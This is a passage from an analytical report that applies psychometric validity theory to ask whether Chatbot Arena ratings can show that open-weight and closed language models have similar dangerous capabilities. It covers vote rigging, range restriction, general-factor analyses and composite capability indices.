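Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its 2024 policy allowed anonymous tests with private results (LMSYS, 2024), but Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several variants. It does so in the current policy, and it marks a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. For a score announced at launch, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it isn't (Arena, 2026). That should prevent another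 substitution like Llama 4's, but developers can still tune the model they release to voters' tastes.

### Copying the style of a stronger model

Open-weight models in particular may look better than they are, because many of them were trained on closed models' answers. Vicuna-13B, the best open-weight model on the arena in May 2023, was a Llama model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

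That year Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much ability such training passes on by training models of up to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitators' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests with checkable answers, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on anything their training examples didn't cover well, and adding more examples barely helped. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. In 2023, imitation therefore made the gap look much smaller than it was, at least to raters who didn't check facts.

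Later work limits how far that finding applies. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. Training one model on another's output in this way is called distillation. One of the smaller models, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 72.6% of problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The same base model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. Tone doesn't affect AIME scores, so this was a real gain in ability.

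The two results are compatible. Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation worked when the examples concentrated on one task, and R1's worked solutions taught a strong base model a specific skill. Distillation can therefore narrow the real gap in the areas it covers and the apparent gap everywhere, because the model picks up a style that it uses in every answer. Arena votes can't show how much of an open-weight model's rating comes from skill and how much from style.

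### Rigged votes and fragile rankings

Anyone can vote on an arena, including people who want a particular model to win. Hiding the models' names is a weak defence, because models have recognisable habits. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, 2025) correctly identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In a simulation built on past votes, about a thousand rigged votes were enough to change a model's rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min and colleagues, 2025) reduced that number to hundreds by also rigging battles between other models, since each result can affect every model's rating.

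Arena uses bot detection and limits how many votes can come from one internet address. According to its changelog, it also discards battles in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name (less than 4% of votes), and since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. These filters make rigging harder, but a careful attacker could recognise models by their style instead of asking for their names.

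Rankings can also depend on very few honest votes. Jenny Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes whose removal would most change the rankings. In one set of about 57,000 arena votes, deleting two changed which model came first.

Changing a rank is much easier than changing a gap, though. The two leading models in that data were almost tied, so a tiny shift could swap them. Kimi K3 has about 41,000 votes and is 39 points behind the leader. To close that gap, someone would have to find battles in which Kimi K3 appeared and add roughly 5,200 forged wins. A new model with 4,000 votes would need about 500 to close the same gap. Rigging could widen or narrow the gap between open-weight and closed models, but these studies show only that it is possible, not that anyone has used it to help either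 group.

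## What would make a rating valid evidence about dangerous capability?

Psychologists use aptitude tests to forecast college grades and questionnaires to diagnose anxiety. Over about a century, they have developed a theory of when a test score justifies a conclusion about something beyond the test. The theory is part of psychometrics, the science of measuring mental attributes, but most of it applies equally well to language models.

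*Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Under this definition, anyone who calls a test valid must also specify what it is valid for.

The same arena rating could be good evidence for one decision and poor evidence for another. An office manager choosing a chat assistant wants to know which model's answers the staff will like. Arena votes are a sample of almost exactly that, so the manager only has to check that the staff resemble arena voters and ask similar things. An official deciding whether a new open-weight model is as dangerous as the best closed models needs evidence about capabilities that arena voters never see.

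### When one test can stand in for another

The modern theory of validity starts with Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which treats a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that people postulate to explain performance. General capability and dangerous capability are both constructs, since evaluators see only particular successes and failures.

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) That number and a description of the conditions are enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but a claim that the test measures anxiety needs much more support. Scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They have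 almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes it unlikely that the test measures academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relationships around a construct such as anxiety its nomological network.

Cronbach and Meehl also discuss a shortcut much like the parity inference. Other psychologists had suggested that if a new test predicts scores on an established one, users could assume it also predicts whatever the old test predicts. Cronbach and Meehl reply that this is accurate only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither has appreciable reliable variation of its own.

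Hacking benchmarks are imperfect too, and Cronbach and Meehl would agree that a criterion is sometimes no better than the test it is used to check. The thermometer, for example, began as a stand-in for people's sense of hot and cold and became the better measure because it gave more regular results, such as steady melting points. A chat rating would have to forecast real attacks better than hacking tests do before it could be preferred to them. Until then, a test in which the model has to break into something is more direct evidence of dangerous capability.

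### Separating a skill from the way it is tested

Two scores can agree because they come from the same method, even if they measure different skills. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different traits, even when they share a method.

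One of their examples is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and took a word-association test of the same four traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, but their ratings of a trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with the word-association score for the same trait. Both measures were somewhat unreliable, which lowers correlations, but correcting for that raises the second range only to 0.18 to 0.28. The children seem to have formed a general impression of each classmate and rated every trait by it. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and had known about it since at least 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality were found to correlate at 0.63.

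Arena's categories for coding, hard prompts and creative writing all use the same method, a vote between two answers. A model that does well in all of them may have broad ability, or it may have a style that voters like whatever the task. Telling these apart would require measuring at least two skills, each in two ways. For instance, if votes on models' answers to security questions measure security skill, they should agree more with the models' success at breaking into test systems than with votes on the models' poetry. If they agree more with the poetry votes, both sets of votes mostly measure how appealing the answers are.

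Discriminant evidence could also support the parity inference. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of "social intelligence" whose parts correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, and often more highly with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. Psychologists concluded that the test had not shown social intelligence to be a separate ability. If hacking tests correlated as highly with general tests as with each other, there would be little reason to treat hacking as a separate ability, and a good measure of general capability would cover it. The inference would still require the chat rating to be a good measure of general capability.

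### Missing content and irrelevant influences

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two broad ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. The test may leave out important parts of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. He thinks every assessment has both problems to some extent.

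An arena rating leaves out nearly everything that a measure of dangerous capability should cover. Voters don't ask models to take over a network, and rare skills barely move a rating. Ratings also reflect influences irrelevant to capability, including tone, length and refusals. Messick distinguishes irrelevant influences that make a test harder for some test-takers from those that make it easier. As a measure of skill, a rating is too low for a closed model that loses votes by refusing, and too high for a model that its developer has tuned to voters' tastes.

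Better statistical methods, such as style control, can reduce the second problem but not the first, because adjusting votes about holiday plans can't show how well a model finds software flaws.

Deciding what counts as irrelevant also takes judgement. Messick gives the example of skill in explaining mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader notion of mathematical power. Similarly, clear explanation doesn't help a model attack a network by itself, but it might matter a lot to a novice who needs guidance through an attack. Chat ratings could therefore be somewhat better evidence about uplift to novices than about autonomous attacks.

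### Whether the attribute has to cause the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this broad idea of validity in *The Concept of Validity* and propose a much simpler one. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because mercury expands as it gets hotter. Researchers should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores, and correlations with other attributes don't determine whether the test is valid.

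By this standard, an arena rating almost certainly doesn't measure hacking ability. If models that chat well also hack well, something else, such as a larger training run, probably improves both, and the rating is then only a proxy for hacking ability. A developer could test this by training a model to hack better, leaving its chat training alone, and checking whether its rating changed. Singh and colleagues ran something close to the reverse test when they trained a small model on arena data, which improved its arena-style answers but not its academic knowledge.

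In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out that the causal definition doesn't specify how much of the variation in scores the attribute must cause. If it must cause all of it, no intelligence test is valid, because mood and motivation also affect scores. If any amount is enough, a test is valid even for attributes that affect scores only remotely. An arena rating would then be a valid measure of hacking ability even if that ability changed only one vote on one security question. Larroulet Philippi concludes that even a causal account has to include the purpose of the measurement.

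The two camps ask for much the same thing before inferring similar dangerous capability from similar ratings. A rating can predict dangerous capability without measuring it, and an official may not care why the prediction works as long as it does. But its usefulness depends on the link between chat preference and dangerous capability staying the same, and developers can break that link by training for one and not the other.

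### The parity inference as a chain

The psychometrician Michael Kane brought validity theory closer to a procedure. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, summarises it as two steps, stating the claims that an interpretation or use of the scores involves and then evaluating them. The claims usually form a sequence of four inferences, which Kane calls scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The parity inference fits this pattern, but each step must hold for the size of the gap between two models, not just for one model's score.

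| Link | What the parity inference assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The votes yield a rating gap that reflects voters' real preferences | Honest votes, a formula that fits them, corrections for known biases |
| Generalisation | The gap would be about the same with other voters and other everyday prompts | Error margins, and similar gaps in new samples of people and prompts |
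| Extrapolation | A small gap in chat preference means a small gap in general capability, and so in dangerous capability | Results for the same models on tests of dangerous skills, including models near the top |
| Decision | A small predicted gap in danger justifies a particular choice about release | Evidence about what happens when people act on the prediction, and how costly the errors are |

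Arena's scoring is fairly sound because it publishes its method, filters suspicious votes and corrects for several biases. Ratings on the general board generalise well to other voters like the site's current users, but the error margins cover only that case. The ratings generalise less well to specialists, since a small gap can reverse on expert prompts.

The argument depends most on extrapolation, which the arena itself supports least. Messick raises a related problem with one of Kane's examples, a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Because the test uses a total score, students can make up for weakness in some algebra skills with strength in others, and Messick thinks Kane should have asked whether that was appropriate. Arena ratings work the same way, since a model can gain as much from pleasant travel advice as from correct code. A cyberattack may not allow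 such trade-offs, because an attacker who can write malware but can't get into the network still fails.

Even if a prediction is accurate, the decision based on it needs separate evidence. A school-readiness test may correctly predict which children will struggle in kindergarten, but that doesn't show that holding them back for a year would help them. Showing that requires a comparison with similar children who started on time. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, considers the accuracy of a prediction and the justification for a decision so different that one word, "validity", shouldn't cover both.

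If one link fails, the ratings no longer support the conclusion, though it may still be true. Two models with similar ratings might also be equally good at hacking, but their ratings wouldn't be evidence of it.

### How much a high correlation leaves open

The obvious way to support extrapolating from ratings to dangerous capability is to show that the two are correlated across many models. If the correlation, *r*, were 0.9, which would be extraordinarily high for a psychological test, ratings would account for 81% (*r*²) of the variance in measured dangerous capability.

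The other 19% is a problem when comparing two particular models. Once the rating has made its prediction, a model's actual capability still scatters around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), measured in standard deviations of the criterion. Two models with the same rating have the same prediction, but each has its own scatter, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{1-r^2} = \sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{1-0.81} \approx 0.62$$

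So two models that voters like equally well still typically differ in dangerous capability by about 0.62 standard deviations. If success rates on a hacking test had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across all models, that would be a gap of about 15 points. If the scatter were bell-shaped, half of equally liked pairs would differ by more than 0.42 standard deviations, and about one in ten by more than a full standard deviation.

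A gap of 39 points, Kimi K3's distance from the leader in late November, is hardly more informative than no gap. If, for illustration, ratings across the whole leaderboard had a standard deviation of 150 points, a 39-point lead would predict an advantage of 0.23 standard deviations in dangerous capability, give or take 0.62. The lower-rated model would have a 35% chance of being the more dangerous one, though it could also be far behind.

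Large rating gaps are stronger evidence than small ones. A 300-point lead predicts an advantage of 1.8 standard deviations, and the chance that the lower-rated model is actually more capable falls to about one in 600. College admissions show the same pattern with a much weaker correlation. In one group of 12,529 American students with good school grades, scores on the SAT admissions test explained only about 12% of the variation in college results. Yet 73% of the highest scorers finished college with an average of at least 3.5 out of 4, against 22% of the lowest scorers. Ratings could similarly be good evidence that today's best open-weight models are far more capable than those of 2023, but poor evidence about how today's compare with the best closed model.

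Some of the scatter could be noise in the hacking test. If 10% of the variance in its scores were random error and the ratings were exact, the typical difference in true capability between equally rated models would be smaller, but still about 0.45 standard deviations.

Inferring equal dangerous capability from equal ratings is even less reliable because it takes two steps, from ratings to general capability and from general capability to dangerous capability. Suppose the correlation at each step is 0.9 and ratings are related to dangerous capability only through general capability. The correlation between ratings and dangerous capability is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and two equally rated models typically differ by 0.83 standard deviations in dangerous capability.

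### Why the correlation falls among the leading models

A correlation over all models is largely a comparison of old, weak models with new, strong ones. Choosing only among the leaders removes most of that contrast. Psychometricians call this range restriction, and they know it well from admissions, where researchers can compare test scores with college grades only for students whom a college let in. If *u* is the standard deviation of ratings among the leading models divided by the standard deviation among all models, the correlation among the leaders is

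$$r_{\text{leaders}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the leaders' ratings have a fifth of the full spread, *u* is 0.2. An overall correlation of 0.9 then falls to about 0.38 (0.18 / 0.47) among the leaders, which are the models people want to compare, and ratings explain only 15% of the variance in their dangerous capability.

| Correlation over all models | Typical difference between two equally rated models, in standard deviations | Correlation among the leaders (a fifth of the spread) |
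|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The correlation falls when the range shrinks because the leaders' ratings vary too little to explain much of the difference in their dangerous capability, not because the scatter in the middle column grows. With an overall correlation of 0.9, two leading models picked at random would typically differ in dangerous capability by 0.67 standard deviations, and two with identical ratings would differ by 0.62. An official who learns that two leading models have the same rating therefore learns almost nothing about whether they are equally dangerous.

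Admissions researchers usually apply the formula in the other direction. They start with the low correlation among admitted students and correct it upwards to estimate how well the test would work for all applicants. That correction would be a mistake here, because the parity inference is about the leading models.

The formula assumes that the relationship between ratings and the criterion is a straight line, that the scatter around the line is equally wide everywhere, and that the rating alone determines which models count as leaders. All three assumptions are doubtful. An analyst might choose the leading models partly for their hacking scores, which restricts both measures. The scatter could widen at the top if developers specialise, or appear to narrow if the best models get nearly every task right.

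The assumption of a straight-line relationship may be the worst of the three. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that completes each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, finishes 36% of attacks, while one that completes each step 98% of the time finishes 67%. A three-point difference in success at each step becomes a 31-point difference in completed attacks. If chat ratings track success at single steps and danger depends on completing whole attacks, a small rating gap can accompany a large gap in danger, even when the ratings put every model in the right order.

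Few frontier models exist, and their ratings cover a narrow range, so any estimate of the correlation between ratings and dangerous capability will be rough. When small samples, unreliable criteria or restricted ranges rule out a proper study of prediction, Messick allows more reliance on other evidence, especially evidence about what the test measures and how relevant that is to the criterion. Chat ratings are also weak on that evidence, which undermines the parity inference. The practical alternative is to test the leading models directly for dangerous skills.

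### One rating, two forecasts

Ratings that predict dangerous capability well overall can still mispredict it for a whole group of models. In education, the usual check for this problem comes from Anne Cleary's work in the 1960s. Researchers fit one line that predicts grades from test scores for all students, then see whether any group consistently does better or worse than the line predicts. If one does, the same score corresponds to different expected grades for different groups. Psychometricians call this differential prediction.

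For language models, the groups would be open-weight and closed. Suppose every 100 rating points add 20 percentage points to a model's success rate on a hacking test, but closed models score 10 percentage points higher than open-weight models with the same rating. A closed model rated 39 points above an open-weight model would then score about 18 percentage points higher on the test. Someone who considered only the rating gap would expect a difference of about 8. A single line fitted to both groups would overestimate the success rates of open-weight models and underestimate those of closed models.

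The error could go either way. Refusals and borrowed style would make ratings understate the capability of closed models relative to open-weight models, while private testing, which mostly helped closed developers, would make ratings overstate it.

Experience with admissions tests shows the risk of guessing whether a test will underpredict or overpredict a group's performance. On average, the tests overpredicted Black and Hispanic students' first-year college grades, though many researchers in the late 1960s had expected them to underpredict how well these students would do. The tests did underpredict women's grades, partly because women took different courses. Errors in the test scores, or a relevant factor missing from the analysis, can also make the relationship between scores and grades look different for two groups when it is the same.

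A check on AI models would have little data. With eight leading open models, eight leading closed ones, and the scatter implied by an overall correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be more than 0.4 standard deviations, so a difference of that size could go undetected. The effective sample is even smaller because several of the models would come from the same company.

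### Validity in tests of AI

AI researchers have started to apply these ideas to their own tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and wrote a checklist for designing better ones. They chose these by screening 46,114 articles from six major venues, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation. Of the 445 articles, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience samples, meaning material that was easy to get.

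Arena does better than most benchmarks on the first point, since it publishes an error margin for every rating. But its prompts are a convenience sample, because they are whatever visitors choose to type. Each voter also decides what "better" means.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that researchers tend to go straight from a vague idea to a test, and recommend defining the idea explicitly first. The vague idea of "dangerous cyber capability", for example, could be defined as the ability to take control of a small company's network without human help, which evaluators could test on simulated networks. With the definition written down, it would be easy to see that few arena prompts have anything to do with this ability.

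Giving two models the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that studies comparing how often attackers can get different AI systems to misbehave need more than the same procedure for a valid result, and that using the same procedure isn't always necessary. For example, if a closed model refuses a hacking task and an open-weight model attempts it, the same prompt tests the closed model's safeguards but the open-weight model's skill.

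Two papers extend the approach to automated testing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models how validity problems compound when an evaluation of AI agents has several automated stages, and notes that construct validity has received little attention in AI evaluation. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines a case in which one AI system scores another on nine dimensions. It starts from the old psychometric lesson that a well-motivated construct doesn't automatically produce a working instrument.

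*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for developers to publish results on each test question. It cites a "validity-centered framework" for AI evaluation that Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Their framework concerns which claims a result can support, for example whether a good score on a mathematics benchmark shows skill at mathematics tests or a broader ability to reason. For an arena, the equivalent of item-level data is the individual votes with their prompts, which would let outsiders check whether two models are close on every kind of request or only on average.

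The main criticism of this programme comes from within psychometrics. Borsboom and colleagues think the broad theory confuses whether a test measures something with whether people should use it. In Larroulet Philippi's account of their view, the theory leaves practitioners with "a daunting job and without clear guidance". An AI evaluator who has to reach a verdict within days of a model's release might well agree. Some AI researchers have a different emphasis, such as Sculley and colleagues, who consider AI competitions the gold standard of rigour. Fresh, hidden problems stop models from succeeding by memory, and new arena prompts give some of the same protection, but neither ensures that the questions test the relevant skill.

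Psychometric methods are difficult to apply to AI models because researchers developed them for thousands of separate people taking the same test. Arena lists hundreds of models, but many are versions of one another, and companies often train them on similar data or on each other's output. Correlations between abilities among these models may reflect how a few dozen developers trained them at one time, and could change when one developer trains a model differently.

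## Does one general ability link chat ratings to dangerous capability?

The best argument for judging danger by chat ratings is that a model that is good at one task tends to be good at others. Psychologists first found this pattern in people. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test also tends to do well at arithmetic and at spotting patterns in shapes. Charles Spearman called whatever these tests have in common *g*, for general intelligence. Similarly, a language model that beats its predecessor at mathematics usually beats it at coding and biology questions too. If one general ability drives all these scores, any decent measure of it should predict how well a model does at other tasks, including hacking.

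Comparisons of weak and strong models give good evidence that dangerous skills rise with general ability, but the evidence that chat-preference votes track general ability is weaker.

### Extracting a general factor

To compute a general factor, an analyst starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst rescales the columns to have the same average and spread, so that no test counts for more just because its scores vary more. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. This sum is the first component, and a model's value on it is used as its general-capability score. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation.

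If there are *k* tests and every pair of them correlates at *r*, the first component's share of the total variance is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They report an average correlation of 0.675 between capability tests. With that average, the formula predicts that the first component will explain 70% of the variance, and the one they extracted explained 70.8%. So the claim that a general factor explains 70% of the variance mostly restates that the tests correlate at nearly 0.7, and it can't show why they correlate.

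### How many factors researchers find

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić (2023) found one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built a combined measure of capability and related it to the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues found that the first component explained 78.3% of the variance for 27 base models, which haven't had chat training.

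A more recent analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a lower figure. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses Epoch's data on benchmarks created since 2023, and its first component captures about half the variance. The difference is probably due largely to the choice of tests. Epoch's include operating a computer, understanding video and research-level mathematics, while most of Ren's are older question-and-answer tests. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores by copying them from similar models, which may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

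Other researchers are still studying how AI abilities are structured. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines the structure over time, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and uses confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure specified in advance. It warns that combined leaderboard scores contain a lot of measurement noise, so a difference in rank may not be a difference in capability.

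### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most models take only a few of the available tests, and old tests become too easy to separate new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way round both problems that is close to item response theory, a family of methods that estimate test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a complete table. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

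$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Models that took different benchmarks can still be compared, because enough benchmarks have some models in common to link them.

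Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says now combines 41 benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As on the arena, only differences between scores are meaningful.

A single ability score for each AI model fits benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' statistical model explained 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. This small drop is good evidence for a general ability, because the correlations would fall much further across categories if skills were narrow.

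### Do dangerous skills follow general capability?

Ren and colleagues examined which safety tests measure something other than general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They also tested models' knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They score less knowledge as safer on these tests and report negative correlations with general capability, so the first three rows below have the opposite sign from theirs.

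| What the test measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 0.88 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 0.86 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 0.81 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Voters' preferences (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, by attack method | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Resistance to flattering the user | −0.67 |

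Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge tracked general capability more closely than scores on graduate-level science tests did. This is the strongest evidence for a link between general ability and danger, but the tests measure what a model knows, not whether it can break into a network. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal training, had a weak negative correlation with general capability, so general scores are a poor guide to how well a model's safeguards work.

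Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Time horizons are a measure closer to dangerous action. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can finish at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both measures and checked it on the others. Their estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, equivalent to a correlation of 0.92.

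Single tests usually did worse. GPQA explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model, although its subject is much closer to METR's tasks than GPQA's science questions are. FrontierMath, a mathematics test, explained 97%, but had data for only about ten models. These samples are small, and a test that resembles a dangerous task may still forecast it badly.

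### How closely votes follow general capability

In Ren and colleagues' data, arena ratings correlated with general capability at 0.62, so they account for about 39% of its variance. Two tests followed general capability more closely: GPQA, at 0.78, and a reading test called QuALITY, at 0.89. Neither test was part of the composite score used to measure general capability, which makes them a fairer comparison than the one Ren and colleagues use. They call the arena's correlation high partly because capability tests correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, but those are correlations between single tests, and a composite averages out much of the noise in single tests.

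Ren and colleagues correlated each test with general capability, not with the other safety tests. We can estimate the correlation between votes and hacking knowledge by multiplying their correlations with general capability, 0.62 × 0.86, which gives 0.53. This assumes that votes and hacking knowledge are related only through general capability, and it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. At 0.53, two models with equal ratings would typically differ in hacking knowledge by 1.20 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 1.41 for two models picked at random.

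The estimate could be too low for today's arena. Ren and colleagues published in July 2024, before the arena introduced style control, and newer ratings may follow capability more closely. The estimate could also be too high for comparisons between open-weight and closed models. All 26 chat models they studied were open-weight, so we can't tell from their data whether the same rating means the same capability in both groups.

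### A small general gap can be a large gap on one task

Even if one ability determined every score, a small gap in that ability could produce a large gap on a particular test. Suppose two models are 0.34 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, and a hypothetical hacking test has a slope of 5. If the test's difficulty lies halfway between the models' abilities, one scores 70% and the other 30%. If the test is one unit easier, the same two models both score above 98%.

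A gap of 0.34 units is realistic because it equals roughly 8 points on the published index, which was the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026. This conversion is based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are about 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the index.

Time horizons magnify small gaps too, because Ho and colleagues' line relates capability to the logarithm of the horizon:

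$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69C - 4.58}$$

An extra 0.34 units multiplies the horizon by about 3.5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, but even that gap means the top model can handle tasks twice as long as the tenth can. These are rough forecasts from a line fitted to 2025 data. A different method gives a smaller gap for early 2026. If open-weight models are four to six months behind and the horizon doubles every five months, closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as open-weight models can.

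### Why the factor forecasts less among the leaders

Most of these correlations come from comparing very unequal models. The chat models Ren and colleagues studied ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. Training compute alone correlated with hazardous biology knowledge at 0.91, more strongly than general capability did. The largest of those models would outscore the smallest on almost any test.

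Epoch AI makes the same point about release dates. METR's tests correlate highly with other tests partly because they cover models released from 2019 (GPT-2 XL) to 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5). If the estimated correlation of 0.53 between votes and hacking knowledge held across the whole leaderboard, range restriction would lower it to about 0.13 among top models with a fifth of the full spread.

The remaining differences between models of similar general capability are in what their developers train for. In Epoch's component analysis, the second component gives positive weight to tests of office work, operating a computer and building factories in the game Factorio, and negative weight to tests of video, physical reasoning and the hardest mathematics. Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The five that scored lowest were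 all from OpenAI.

This second component is only borderline significant, so it could be partly chance. But it separates models by how well they carry out tasks with many steps, a skill that autonomous cyberattacks and long unsupervised work also require. Two models with the same general score could therefore differ in the skill that matters most for danger.

Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model's errors. It overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic put more effort into code and Google into images.

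Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, and the scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for that work. Both worlds would produce similar tables of scores. Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

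Inferring equal dangerous capability from equal scores is much safer in a deep world than in a contingent one, where an open-weight developer could match the leaders on popular tests without doing the work that makes a model good at breaking into networks. Scores could also understate dangerous capability. Epoch notes that highly specialised models may get low index scores despite being very capable in their field. Since anyone can modify an open-weight model, someone could train one specially for hacking, and the original model's index score would be no guide to the modified version's hacking ability.

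### How far behind open models are on composite indices

Composite indices measure general capability more directly than chat votes do. The estimates below use two indices, so the point gaps in the last row aren't comparable with those in the rows above.

| Estimate | Period | Lag of open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 7 points |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) | 8 points |
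| Mozilla, from Epoch's data | September 1, 2026 | not given for that day | 5 points |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | 31 points |

Epoch AI compared its October 2025 gap to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For the 2026 estimate, it took the best open-weight model available on each day, found the most recent date when the leading model wasn't significantly better, and averaged the lags. This test is lenient because the open-weight model had to score higher in only 5% of the resampled datasets. Requiring the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher raises the lag from four months to six.

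Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their most capable models, and the index covers only models with enough public results.

The gap also depends on the measurement date. Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 152.7, almost nine points apart, while Mozilla reports a five-point gap for September 1.

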